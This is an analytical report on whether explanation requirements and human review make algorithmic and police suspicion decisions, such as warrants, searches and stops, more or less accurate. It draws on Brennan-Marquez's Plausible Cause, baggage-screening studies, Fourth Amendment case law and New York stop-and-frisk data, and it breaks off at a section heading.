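# Explanation, human review and accuracy in algorithmic suspicion decisions

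## What is being asked, and how errors are counted

Police forces, courts, border services and welfare agencies use algorithms to pick out people or places for closer attention. The algorithm may be a one-page points scheme or a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. It turns data about a person or place into a score, and a high enough score produces a flag, which marks the case as suspicious or high-risk. Officials then make a suspicion decision, meaning they decide whether that particular person or place is likely enough to be linked to wrongdoing or danger to justify a search, stop, investigation or detention.

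The law often requires that someone be able to explain such a decision, or that a person look at the case before anyone acts on it. Most of the reasons for wanting this have nothing to do with accuracy, and the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez, writing about American search-and-seizure law, defends explanation mainly on those other grounds. But in footnote 111 of *Plausible Cause* (2017), he considers how the requirement affects the error rate. He writes that it need not lower accuracy and might raise it: "Which way they cut is an empirical question". Human oversight of an automated process may correctly exclude false positives (cases flagged although there was no wrongdoing) or incorrectly exclude true positives, and its effect on accuracy depends on which it does more.

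Brennan-Marquez gives the question two sentences and a citation in the footnote, and doesn't pursue it further. Settling it requires counting errors, and the share of searches that succeed can be misleading. That share can rise after an agency introduces review even if the agency is making more mistakes than before.

### Three demands

"Explanation" and "oversight" cover at least three separate requirements, and Brennan-Marquez wants all of them: the tool's outputs must be intelligible, the police must explain why the facts point to wrongdoing, and a judge must scrutinise that explanation. These requirements are coherent as a legal proposal, but anyone measuring accuracy has to assess them separately because each affects a different thing at a different time.

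One possible requirement is that the model be interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output. This requirement applies before any case arises, because it limits which models an agency may build or buy. If the best simple model predicts as well as the best complicated one, the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy and may even improve it, since people can spot a coding mistake or an absurd variable in a model they can read. If the complicated model predicts better, the requirement reduces accuracy across all the cases the agency screens, including those no official reviews. Some agencies instead keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method generates afterwards. This doesn't change the model's predictions, so it can affect accuracy only through the person reading the explanation.

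Requiring officials to give reasons can change how they behave, whether or not an algorithm is involved. Lawyers call this kind of rule an explanatory standard, under which a decision counts as justified only if someone can say why the facts support it. An officer who has to write down why he stopped somebody may give up the stops he can't give a reason for. Those may be bad stops, but some may be good ones based on a real pattern that nobody can put into words. An officer who has learned which phrases are accepted may not give up any stops.

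In this report, human review means that a person can confirm or reject the algorithm's output before anyone acts on it. An override is any decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, in either direction. Review applies to one case at a time and does not change the model. The reviewer may not have to give a reason, and the model may be completely opaque. For example, a clerk can see that two photographs show different men without knowing how the software matched them.

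Explanation, human review and accuracy don't always reinforce one another. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of machine recommendations. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians made significantly worse choices. So an explanation can weaken the human review it was supposed to support. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) puts explainability and the authority to override under separate headings, which seems right.

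### Four outcomes

Suppose the police screen 1,000 homes for illegal weapons, and 100 of the homes have one. That share, 10%, is the base rate. The algorithm scores every home and flags those that score above a threshold the police choose. Suppose it flags 100 homes.

| | Weapon | No weapon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 20 false positives | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 880 true negatives | 900 |
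| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, here 80 out of 100. Sensitivity is the share of all real cases that the process catches. It is also 80 out of 100, but the two match only because the example uses round numbers. A false negative is a real case that the process misses, either because the algorithm never flagged it or because a reviewer rejected the flag. Research on airport baggage screening, which provides some of the better evidence on people checking machines, uses terms from signal detection theory for these outcomes, namely hit, false alarm, miss and correct rejection. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* shows how the two sets of terms correspond.

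Overall accuracy in the example is 96%, since 960 of the 1,000 homes are classified correctly. But police who flagged nobody would be right about 900 homes and score 90%. When real cases are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how rare they are, so it is more useful to compare two ways of handling the same population.

Precision also depends on how common weapons are. If the same algorithm is used in a district where only 10 homes in 1,000 have a weapon, and it still catches 80% of weapons and wrongly flags the same fraction of innocent homes, it produces 8 correct flags and 22 false ones. Its precision drops from 80% to about 27%. Raising the threshold for a flag usually produces fewer flags, with a larger share of them correct, but misses more weapons. Lowering it usually does the reverse.

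Precision also describes a batch and gives little information about any one member of it. Brennan-Marquez reports an example from Rich's *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), in which a police agency searches ten people, five of them almost certainly guilty and five almost certainly not. The average chance of finding something is 50%, and Rich's legal point is that this average can't justify the five hopeless searches. The example is also the ideal case for human review, because a reviewer who can tell the two groups apart can remove every error without losing a real case. If each of the ten had instead had a 50% chance of being guilty, precision would have been the same, but the reviewer would have had no basis for telling them apart.

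### The break-even rule

Let p be precision before review. Let t be the share of true flags that the reviewer keeps, and f the share of false flags they keep. A perfect reviewer has t = 1 and f = 0, while a reviewer who keeps every flag has t = 1 and f = 1.

Without review, officials act on every flag and are right in a share p of them. With review there are two ways to be right about a flag: keep a true one, which happens in a share pt of cases, or reject a false one, which happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − f). Review therefore adds correct decisions only if pt + (1 − p)(1 − f) is greater than p, which rearranges to

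(1 − p)(1 − f) > p(1 − t).

The left side represents the false flags the reviewer removes, and the right side represents the true flags the reviewer discards. Together they express footnote 111 in symbols.

Of the 100 flags in the table, 80 are correct. A reviewer who rejects half the false flags and 10% of the true ones removes 10 errors and creates 8, so correct decisions rise from 80 to 82. If another reviewer also rejects half the false flags but rejects 15% of the true ones, review removes 10 errors and creates 12, leaving 78 correct decisions, fewer than with no review.

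Yet precision rises under both reviewers. The careful one passes on 82 flags, of which 72 are right, about 88%. The trigger-happy one passes on 78, of which 68 are right, about 87%. Precision rises whenever the reviewer rejects false flags at a higher rate than true ones (t > f). Almost any reviewer who does better than chance will meet this condition, but meeting it doesn't show whether there are fewer mistakes.

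An agency can measure precision because it searches the homes that are still flagged after review and counts the weapons. It doesn't search the homes that the reviewer cleared, so it never learns which of those flags were true. In its records the two reviewers look nearly identical, with precision of 88% and 87%. To find t, someone has to act on a random sample of the rejected flags or add cases with known answers to the ones under review. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how airports use the second method, projecting stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto X-rays of real luggage and recording whether screeners catch them. In its checklist, the EDPS similarly recommends regularly injecting simulated anomalies, and tracking how often reviewers detect errors and how often they override. An override rate alone would not be enough, since the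 harmful reviewer in our example rejects more flags than the other, 22 out of 100 compared with 18.

Equivalently, review helps if (1 − f)/(1 − t), the rate at which the reviewer rejects false flags divided by the rate at which he rejects true ones, exceeds p/(1 − p), the odds that a flag is right. At 50% precision he only has to reject false flags at a higher rate than true ones. At 80% the rate has to be more than four times as high, and at 95% more than nineteen times. The reviewer therefore has to be better at telling false flags from true ones as the algorithm improves. Brennan-Marquez imagines a weapons-finding tool whose precision climbs from 30% to 80% as it learns. With the early version, the trigger-happy reviewer removes 35 false flags and four or five true ones out of every 100 flags. With the later version, he removes more true flags than false ones.

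Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, compared inspectors' decisions with a machine's on 33,819 X-ray images of real bags from a security checkpoint. About 63% of the machine's flags were right. The inspectors rejected roughly 90% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones. At that flag accuracy, review reduces errors if the ratio of those two rates is above about 1.7, and here it was 9. Per 100 flags, review would remove about 33 errors and create 6. The calculation treats the inspectors' decisions as if they had been reviews of the flags, and it relies on one expert's opinion of which bags held contraband, so the exact figures are uncertain. However, the ratio is far enough above 1.7 that review would still reduce errors even if the figures were off by a good deal.

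### When the two errors differ in cost

So far a pointless search and a missed weapon have counted the same, and hardly anyone believes that they are. To weight them, multiply the left side of the rule by the cost of a false positive and the right side by the cost of a false negative:

(1 − p)(1 − f) × cost of a false positive > p(1 − t) × cost of a false negative.

The trigger-happy reviewer prevents 10 wrongful searches but lets 12 weapons through, so he is worth having if a wrongful search is more than 1.2 times as bad as a missed weapon. The careful reviewer prevents 10 wrongful searches and lets 8 weapons through, so he is worth having unless a missed weapon is more than 1.25 times as bad as a wrongful search. Both ratios are close to 1, so reasonable people could easily disagree about whether either reviewer is worth having.

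*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same sort of weighting to AI models that check other systems' work. Out of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, giving the checker a detailed record of how the work was done cut missed errors from 7 to none but raised false alarms from 195 to 300. That change is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. Because the checkers are language models, these rates can't be applied to police or caseworkers, but any agency would have to do the same calculation.

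Brennan-Marquez remarks that Fourth Amendment law (the US constitutional rules on searches and seizures) often ignores false negatives, because failing to search somebody intrudes on nobody. He adds that false negatives do matter to government as a whole, not least because it can be very important whose wrongdoing goes unnoticed. The formula supports this in a crude way, since the best possible reviewer would reject every flag if false negatives were given zero weight.

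### Cases nobody flagged

Reviewing only flagged cases cannot recover the ones the algorithm missed. If the algorithm catches a share s of all real cases and the reviewer keeps a share t of those, the whole process catches s times t, which is at most s. In the example, both reviewers miss the 20 weapons in unflagged homes, and sensitivity falls from 80% to 72% with the careful reviewer and to 68% with the other reviewer.

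One way round this is to let the reviewer see unflagged cases as well. Huang and colleagues' inspectors caught 339 items that the machine had missed, which they could do only because they looked at bags the machine had passed. But reviewing unflagged cases takes more labour and produces new false positives. In the example, a reviewer would have to go through 900 unflagged homes to look for 20 weapons. If he found half of them and wrongly suspected 2.5% of the innocent homes, he would add 10 correct flags and 22 false ones. Another way, which takes less work, is to audit a sample, and the EDPS suggests in its checklist that audit samples include negative outcomes as well as positive ones. A sample will find few of the missed cases, but it gives an estimate of how many there are.

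The other way is to lower the threshold and use review to remove some of the false flags. Suppose a lower threshold gives 150 flags, 90 of them right. Without review, there would be 60 pointless searches, which may be more than the police or the public will tolerate. The careful reviewer would leave 81 right flags and 30 wrong ones. Compared with the original threshold and no review, that is one more weapon found and ten more pointless searches, which is not clearly an improvement. A sharper reviewer, who rejected three-quarters of the false flags and the same 10% of the true ones, would leave 81 right and 15 wrong, which is better than the original 80 and 20 in both respects. Review then lowers false negatives, even though the reviewer never sees an unflagged case, because it makes the lower threshold tolerable. This requires a good reviewer with time for 150 cases instead of 100.

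This assumes that t and f stay the same when the threshold changes, and they probably don't. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated X-rays with the help of an explosives detector, and found that the screeners' compliance with its alarms depended on the alarms' precision. After many false alarms, people may start to ignore the alarm altogether, which Huegli (2021), in a newsletter article on the same study with the same title, calls the cry-wolf effect. So a lower threshold may produce extra true flags that the reviewer then dismisses. In face recognition, a stricter threshold leaves fewer false matches, but those that remain are harder for people to spot, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). Screeners who rarely see a real threat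 also become less inclined to report one, which is partly why airports project fake bombs into the luggage images.

### What a reviewer needs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In its pure form, t = 1 and f = 1, and the outcome is exactly what the algorithm would have produced alone. Such review wastes a salary and gives false comfort, but it adds no errors to the algorithm's own. The harm appears when the results are compared with those of a person working unaided. The EDPS paper cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

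The opposite failing is to reject flags on principle, which CNIL (2024), France's data protection authority, calls aversion bias. It does much more harm than the other failing when the algorithm is good. A reviewer who rejects half of the 100 flags at random loses 40 true ones and removes only 10 false ones, so correct decisions drop from 80 to 50. Precision stays at 80%, so nobody looking at search results would notice the drop.

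Real reviewers tend to do some of each, and not always in the right cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment on distinguishing lies from truth, people advised by a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time, though they could have matched the model by agreeing with it. Telling them how accurate and how confident the model was did not close the gap. The same paper cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people and AI together tend to do better on tasks where people outperform the AI, and worse where the AI outperforms people.

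Some of what a reviewer needs is organisational. The EDPS paper lists four conditions from earlier research: the means to intervene, relevant information, the agency to use those means, and intentions that fit the job. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims, shows how the last condition can fail. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but management set volume targets, and many notices went out without proper review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task and divides the information condition into three parts: the relevant cue has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and read it correctly.

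Availability matters most, and the arithmetic supports this. Even a reviewer with time, authority and good intentions needs some sign that distinguishes true flags from false ones.

If the reviewer has only the model's inputs, and the model has already used them well, then the remaining true and false flags will look alike, and t and f will be about equal. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) formalizes this with algorithmically indistinguishable cases, which are groups of inputs within which no algorithm of a given class has significant predictive power. A person can still improve predictions within such a group by using information that isn't in the inputs. For example, a physician who has examined the patient knows things that aren't in the X-ray, and may improve on an algorithm even if it reads X-rays better than the physician does.

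Brennan-Marquez reaches nearly the same conclusion from the law of drug dogs. He asks whether an official using a tool has grounds, in context, to tell its true positives from its false ones. A dog's handler often does, because the handler is at the scene. In one case he cites, a court found a well-trained dog's alert unreliable mostly because of the sweltering heat and novel circumstances. An officer holding a printout with an address on it has no such context for judging whether the result is a false positive.

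Extra information is also not enough if reviewers can't tell that the algorithm lacked it. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) points out that in many settings people have no clear idea what information the algorithm has. An officer who opens the file on a flagged home and sees that the tenant has an old weapons conviction may well take it as confirmation. If the conviction had already raised the score, he has counted the same fact twice.

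## A hypothetical weapons detector and the dispute over explanation

Brennan-Marquez builds his article around the imaginary weapons-finding tool mentioned earlier, which he calls the Contraband Detector. It uses more than a hundred inputs to identify homes likely to contain illegal weapons, but it displays only the address, so the police don't know which inputs mattered. They do know that about 80% of the homes it flags turn out to have a weapon. In his example, the tool flags 285 Court St., Apt. 2L, and the New York police ask a judge for a warrant to search it. When the judge asks why they suspect this apartment, they can cite only the 80% rate.

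Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse to sign the warrant, and he expects most readers to share the intuition. If the judge should sign, it is hard to see what the judge is for, since the police could let the tool issue its own warrants. Brennan-Marquez imagines that too, and calls it the Automatic Warrant Machine. But it is hard to explain why the judge should refuse, because a probability of 80% ought, on its face, to satisfy a rule about probable cause.

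### Probable cause and plausible cause

American police need probable cause to make an arrest or search a home. The courts' working definition of probable cause is a substantial basis for concluding that a search would uncover evidence of wrongdoing (Berman, 2020, *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*). For a brief street stop, officers need only reasonable suspicion, which is a lower standard but still requires them to be able to point to specific facts and what they inferred from them. A judge normally decides whether to grant a warrant before police search a home, but judges review street stops only afterwards, if at all.

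The Supreme Court has been very reluctant to attach a number to either standard. Brennan-Marquez admits that the reasons may be practical, but he thinks a better explanation is that the standards have always been about plausibility rather than likelihood. An inference is probable if it is likely to be true given the known facts, and one can work that out from past frequencies without understanding how the facts and the inference are connected. An inference is plausible if, supposing it were true, it would explain the known facts better than rival accounts do. Better explanations are simpler, cover more of the facts and fit what we already believe about the world.

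The two usually go together, but he gives an example in which they don't. Evan, an otherwise healthy eighteen-year-old with heart palpitations, reads online about Marfan's syndrome, a rare tissue disorder that also produces long, thin limbs. Evan is much lankier than his parents. Marfan's would neatly explain both his palpitations and his build, and he would be sensible to call a doctor, but only two or three people in 10,000 have it. Even if his symptoms made him a hundred times likelier than average to have it, his chance would be only 2 or 3%.

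The Contraband Detector is the reverse case, a probable inference with no explanation. Brennan-Marquez also gives a hypothetical example in which the theory is clear: 80% of homes using ten times the average amount of electricity have turned out to be drug laboratories. He would refuse a warrant here too, because the occupant may be a keen cook or run a computer server at home, and the electricity bill alone can't be used to compare those explanations with the guilty one. The problem with this example is that the 80% figure already accounts for such innocent occupants, who are among the other 20%. But the figure doesn't show whether this particular house belongs to one of them, and finding out requires more information about the house.

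Brennan-Marquez finds the same idea in *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). Police with a warrant to search a tavern for heroin also patted down the customers, and found heroin on a man playing pinball. The Supreme Court held that search unlawful because the officers knew nothing about him except that he was there. Brennan-Marquez doubts that the search would have been lawful even if a study had shown that 51% of the tavern's weekday afternoon customers had some link to drugs.

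A plausibility standard can therefore reduce accuracy in two ways. It produces false negatives by stopping the police from acting on the detector's alerts even when they are likely to be correct. It may also produce false positives by letting the police act on a plausible explanation that is unlikely to be true. Brennan-Marquez mostly leaves aside whether an inference has to be numerically likely as well as plausible.

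He doesn't think the difference mattered much until recently. When police had to put their theory of wrongdoing into words, judges could use the explanation to keep searches aimed at roughly the right people and places. A machine that predicts well without giving an explanation breaks this link between explanation and accuracy. He may be right, but that depends on evidence about how well aimed the explained searches were, and the New York street stops in the *Floyd* litigation seem to count against him.

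### A traveller, three passengers and a dog

In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), drug agents stopped Andrew Sokolow at Honolulu airport. He had spent more than twenty hours flying to Miami and back for a stay of about 48 hours. He had checked no luggage, had paid $2,100 in twenty-dollar bills, seemed nervous, and had given the airline a phone number listed under another name. The Court accepted that an innocent traveller might do any one of these things but held that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion. Justice Marshall, dissenting, considered the facts one at a time and found each weak. Brennan-Marquez thinks Marshall was answering the wrong question, because the majority wanted to know which story best fitted all the facts together. During argument, Justice Stevens asked what would happen if the trip had fallen on Super Bowl weekend. Brennan-Marquez suggests that such an obvious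 innocent story might have changed the result.

In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police stopped a car and found crack cocaine and about $700 in small bills. None of the three men inside would say whose drugs they were, so the officers arrested all three. Pringle, one of the three, argued that the chance the drugs were his was one in three, too low for an arrest. The Court replied that the men were probably in business together, since a dealer would be unlikely to bring along an innocent person who could give evidence against him. Brennan-Marquez takes this as another example of a court preferring a story to a number. But the story also raises the probability. One in three is right only if exactly one man was guilty, and if dealers seldom travel with innocent passengers, the chance that each man was guilty is well above a third.

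*Florida v. Harris* (2013) is the closest case to the Contraband Detector because it concerns a detection tool that can't explain its alerts. A trained dog had signalled that it smelled drugs. Florida's supreme court wanted the state to produce full records of the dog's reliability before a court could find probable cause. The US Supreme Court rejected any such checklist and held that courts must look at all the facts surrounding the alert. Lower courts have since tended to check the dog's training first, then the circumstances of the particular alert. One appeals court sent a case back because nobody had established whether the dog was reacting to drug residue on a stash of banknotes or just to banknotes.

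Brennan-Marquez approves of *Harris* and takes the same view of radar guns, whose readings he considers never sufficient without some attention to the surroundings. Many scholars dislike the decision. Brennan-Marquez cites an article by Richard Myers that uses Bayes' theorem to show that a dog's alert is often poor evidence of drugs, for the same reason that the detector's precision falls in a district with few weapons. *Harris* is a step backwards for anyone trying to count errors, because a dog's field record is the closest a court is likely to get to a measured precision, and a gap in that record need no longer defeat the prosecution's case.

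### The case for going by success rates

Some legal scholars, most prominently Jane Bambauer, Christopher Slobogin and Ric Simmons, would let the judge sign. Their argument starts with an officer who says that a driver seemed drunk because the car was weaving. The officer has never seen this driver before, and he suspects drink only because weaving cars often have drunk drivers. His evidence seems specific to this driver, but without the generalisation it wouldn't be incriminating. Bambauer accepts that some generalisations are finer than others, but holds that the nature of the prediction doesn't change. Slobogin has called "the distinction between individualized and generalized suspicion meaningless".

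If all suspicion is statistical, the police may as well use good statistics. Simmons proposes using big data for both probable cause and reasonable suspicion, with numerical thresholds. Slobogin would make the required success rate depend on how intrusive the search is, so that a quick question requires a lower rate than a bedroom search. Berman disagrees with all of these proposals but acknowledges that they could catch more crime with fewer searches of innocent people, and leave less room for the prejudices of officers and judges. Officers can imagine or invent a "furtive movement", and Bambauer points out that the evidence courts like best, which is specific to the suspect, is often just as easy to imagine or invent.

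To answer the worry that a success rate alone would permit too much, Bambauer also wants courts to consider hassle, the chance that an innocent person gets searched. In a puzzle devised by the legal scholar Orin Kerr, a study finds marijuana in 60% of the rooms in a university's dormitories. If the police search every room, they succeed 60% of the time, but they also search every innocent student. In the earlier example of 1,000 homes, they search only 20 of the 900 innocent ones, or about 2%. A limit on hassle would forbid the dormitory search and allow the other, without anyone having to decide which evidence was individual.

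Brennan-Marquez grants that all evidence is statistical at some level, but replies that suspicion is particular because of how the pieces of evidence fit together, and that judges have duties besides reducing errors. American law sometimes deliberately excludes informative evidence. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors should not have told a sentencing jury about a murderer's membership in a white racist prison gang, because in that case it proved only his abstract beliefs. Justice Thomas, the sole dissenter, objected that the membership was obviously evidence of the man's character. He was probably right about that, but the other justices did not think it settled the matter. If the Contraband Detector turned out to rely on religion or political membership, Brennan-Marquez would want a judge to know, even if those inputs predicted weapons well.

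### Testing the machine, and adding what it missed

Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, agrees that probable cause isn't simple probability, but he thinks the Contraband Detector couldn't exist. It is supposed to make its predictions out of context, yet the more than one hundred inputs it draws on are that context. If the model depends on whether an address is a house or an apartment, then entering "Apt. 2L" must move the figure for that address up or down from 80%. A real tool would give different addresses different probabilities, and a judge could ask for the one that applied to this apartment.

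An outsider can still examine a black-box model by changing one input at a time and watching the output. The police can question the engineers about their assumptions and training data, and can test the model on cases held back from training, usually about a tenth of the total. These methods don't fully explain how a hundred inputs combine, and Selbst says that for many models no person could follow a full explanation. He doubts that the law needs one. When an anonymous caller reports a crime, courts want signs that the tip is reliable, but they have never demanded to know how the caller connected what he saw with a crime. For a predictive tool, the equivalent signs of reliability are a record of correct predictions and access for auditors.

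So he wants anyone who demands an explanation to ask a specific question. If the worry is race, an auditor can vary race and the things that go with it and measure how much the score changes. This answers much of *Plausible Cause* well, and it would catch the detector that relied on religion. It works less well against Brennan-Marquez's main reason for case-by-case review, which is that nobody can be sure in advance which values a case will raise. A judge who reads the explanation may notice a problem that the auditor didn't think to test for.

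Selbst is most persuasive when he returns to *Sokolow* and asks what the story contributed. As far as he can see, it contributed more facts. The Super Bowl would have mattered because it was another fact, and a model that included it would also have lowered its estimate of guilt. He then imagines a machine, the Kontraband Detektor, that shows the court its six inputs. If the inputs are the facts about Sokolow's trip, the justices agree with it. If they are six different facts with the same probability of guilt, the justices may balk, and the only difference is whether the combination feels right to them. He concludes that intuition plays the role Brennan-Marquez assigns to plausibility.

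That leaves intuition with a smaller role, which Selbst calls a sanity check, in which a person notices that the model lacked a relevant fact and supplies it. As with the tenant's old conviction in the earlier example, this helps only if the model hadn't already counted the fact. Machines can handle far more information and lack an officer's personal biases, though Selbst warns that modellers' choices affect both accuracy and fairness. He also quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on several studies in which people did worse than a formula even after seeing its score. They overruled it because they thought they knew more about the case, and they were wrong more often than not, so police reviewers who did the same would fail the break-even rule.

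Michael Rich, whose ten-person search example appeared earlier, puts more trust in the extra fact. Brennan-Marquez quotes him as arguing that a person can always, at least potentially, add a relevant piece of information to the analysis, while an algorithm can use only the information its training prepared it for and so can't consider the whole picture. Footnote 111 cites this part of Rich's article. As a claim about what is possible, this is hard to deny. However many inputs the detector has, an officer might walk past Apt. 2L and see that the building burned down last week. Improving the model can't rule this out, because relevant events can happen after its data was collected.

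But the word "potentially" matters, because the argument shows only that a person could improve on the algorithm in any given case, and the number of errors depends on how often people do. The argument also applies better to some reviewers than to others. The officer outside the building can see that it has burned down, but a judge deciding on a warrant normally has only what the police have written, with no lawyer for the tenant there to add anything. If the application consists of the detector's output, the judge has less information than the detector had.

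### If the detector were nearly perfect

In Berman's version of the puzzle, an officer stops a car that has rolled through a stoplight and runs the licence plate, and a model with 80% accuracy predicts drugs in the trunk. Berman accepts that such models may well predict better than people do, and her argument doesn't depend on their mistakes. In her view, accuracy is necessary, because a search on bad odds is always unjustified, but it is never sufficient, because individual suspicion also protects human dignity, personal autonomy and fair procedure, which even a very accurate statistical prediction doesn't take into account. Under her rule, the officer can't search on the prediction alone, so out of 100 such cars, the 80 with drugs in them all drive away unless the officer finds other evidence. A better estimate of that number couldn't settle whether protecting dignity justifies letting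 them go.

Suppose the detector improved, so that 999 of every 1,000 homes it named had a weapon. Berman would still refuse the warrant if the prediction was all the police had. So would Brennan-Marquez, who won't accept even a radar gun's reading by itself. Bambauer, Slobogin and Simmons would have even less reason to object than they had at 80%. Rich's argument would still hold in principle but lose nearly all its practical force, since the person with the extra fact could prevent at most one mistaken search in a thousand and would do more harm than good by wrongly rejecting two correct flags.

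No accuracy figure can therefore settle most of the disagreement over whether the judge should sign, or the argument over whether all evidence is statistical, which concerns what counts as evidence about a person. But each side also relies on testable claims. Rich's argument depends on people having useful extra facts and using them well. Selbst's depends on audits finding the faults that matter, and on machines doing better than police officers at this particular task. The supporters of success rates expect numbers to limit biased discretion, which Berman calls an illusion when the numbers are fixed thresholds. Brennan-Marquez predicts that officials who know they will have to explain themselves will police their own conduct, and that judges will scrutinise what the officials write.

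### How closely judges read

He asks the judge to test whether the explanation makes sense, weigh it against the best innocent account, and check it against constitutional and other legal values. Until recently there was very little evidence about whether judges do this. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) counts only four empirical studies of search warrants in practice over the past 45 years.

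The largest study of warrant review so far is *Unwarranted Warrants?* by de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025. The three-year study used data from the statewide electronic platform through which police in Utah apply for warrants. It found that 98% of reviews eventually ended in approval, and that judges approved more than 93% of applications the first time. The median review took three minutes. Judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds.

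Speed alone is weak evidence of a careless review, because a short, routine application may need only a minute. The authors accounted for the warrants' length and complexity and still concluded that judges seem not to read many of them carefully or in full. In a statement to KSL NewsRadio, the Utah Judiciary said that the report contained some inaccuracies and that its methods had problems. The study covers only Utah, although the reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, thinks other states probably have the same shortcomings.

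The 98% approval rate could come from judges who review applications carefully or from judges who approve nearly everything unread. Careful judges would approve 98% of applications if 98% deserved it, which might happen if officers who expect a judge to read their reasons hold back weak cases, as Brennan-Marquez hopes. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how many searches found what the police were looking for and what happened in the cases the judges refused. Review may also have helped with some of the roughly 5% of applications that failed at first and succeeded later, if the police added evidence or narrowed the search rather than just changing the wording.

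The approval rate limits how many errors refusals can remove. Suppose the police send a judge 100 applications based on the Contraband Detector, 80 of which are correct, and the judge refuses 2, as the Utah figure would suggest. Correct decisions would rise from 80 to 82 if both refused applications were false flags, and fall to 78 if both were true ones. The Utah data can't show whether judges would be stricter with a machine's output than with an officer's account. But if they treated the two alike, nearly all of the accuracy would have to come from the detector and whatever the police did before applying.

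## New York street stops when officers had to write down their reasons

In March 2013, New York City's police department ordered officers to give their supervisors a written account of why they had made each street stop. The order came close to testing Brennan-Marquez's prediction that officials who must explain themselves will regulate their own conduct. No algorithm chose whom to stop. The department's records of more than three million stops from the years around the order show whether officers' suspicions became more accurate.

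### Ticking boxes

Police may stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion. After each stop, New York officers had to record their reasons on a form called the UF-250, which had no space for a narrative. They chose the suspected crime from 113 categories and ticked one or more circumstances, such as "suspicious bulge", "changed direction", "furtive movements" or "high crime area" (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016, *Precinct or Prejudice?*).

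These forms became the main evidence in a class action by black and Hispanic New Yorkers whom the police had stopped. In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* (2013), Judge Shira Scheindlin held the city liable for violating the plaintiffs' constitutional rights. Between January 2004 and June 2012, the police made 4.4 million stops. About 6% ended in an arrest, 6% in a summons, and 88% in no further action. Officers frisked the person in 52% of stops and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks. They failed to name a specific suspected crime on 1% of forms in 2004 and 36% in 2009.

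The two most familiar reasons were among the vaguest. Officers ticked "high crime area" on about 55% of forms and "furtive movements" on about 42%. According to *The End of Intuition Based High Crime Areas*, nobody has told officers how large a high crime area may be or how recent the crime must be, and lower courts have done little to check officers' claims about these areas.

A low arrest rate doesn't prove that the stops were unlawful, since a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be wrong. According to Prison Legal News, the city argued that arrests were rare because the stops were preventing crimes. The court was not persuaded. By that reasoning, every stop without an arrest would count as a success, so no arrest rate could be low enough to show a problem.

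An expert witness, Jeffrey Fagan, sorted the stops by the boxes officers had ticked. He treated "furtive movements" alone as not enough to justify a stop, but "furtive movements" together with "high crime area" as enough. From this analysis Scheindlin found that at least 200,000 stops lacked reasonable suspicion, though she thought the real number was probably far higher. Those 200,000 were less than 5% of the total, so nearly all the stops had a written reason that passed a lenient test. Most of those stops still led to no further police action.

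Goel and colleagues estimated how likely a stop for suspected criminal possession of a weapon was to find one. They chose these stops, about a quarter of the total, because the form recorded whether the officer found a weapon. They fitted a statistical model to 301,513 weapon stops from 2009 and 2010, using only facts available just before the stop: the circumstances the officer ticked, the place and time, the suspect's sex, race, age and build, and how often earlier stops nearby had succeeded. The model had 7,705 variables, including every pairwise combination of these facts.

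They then applied the model to 288,158 weapon stops from the next two years. About 3% of those stops found a weapon, usually a knife. In 43% of all the stops, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was less than 1%, and in 19% it was less than 0.5%. The model predicted well on this new data. Given one stop that found a weapon and one that didn't, it rated the stop that found a weapon higher 83% of the time.

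Officers may have noticed things that the form left out. Goel and colleagues reply that a stop must rest on reasons an officer can put into words, so a hunch he can't record is a dubious legal defence. Such hunches would still count towards accuracy if they led officers to weapons, but they can't have done so often, because the 3% success rate already includes any weapons found that way.

An officer's reason, like the Contraband Detector's flag, is wrong more often where weapons are rare. Ball (2018), in *The Plausible and the Possible*, imagines a place where 1% of people carry guns, and where 99% of carriers and 10% of everyone else show a suspicious bulge. Ten out of eleven people with a bulge are unarmed. Ball complains that courts ask whether the facts are consistent with crime and tend to defer to officers who can list such facts. An officer who ticks "suspicious bulge" meets that test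 without saying how many innocent people look the same.

### The order of 5 March 2013

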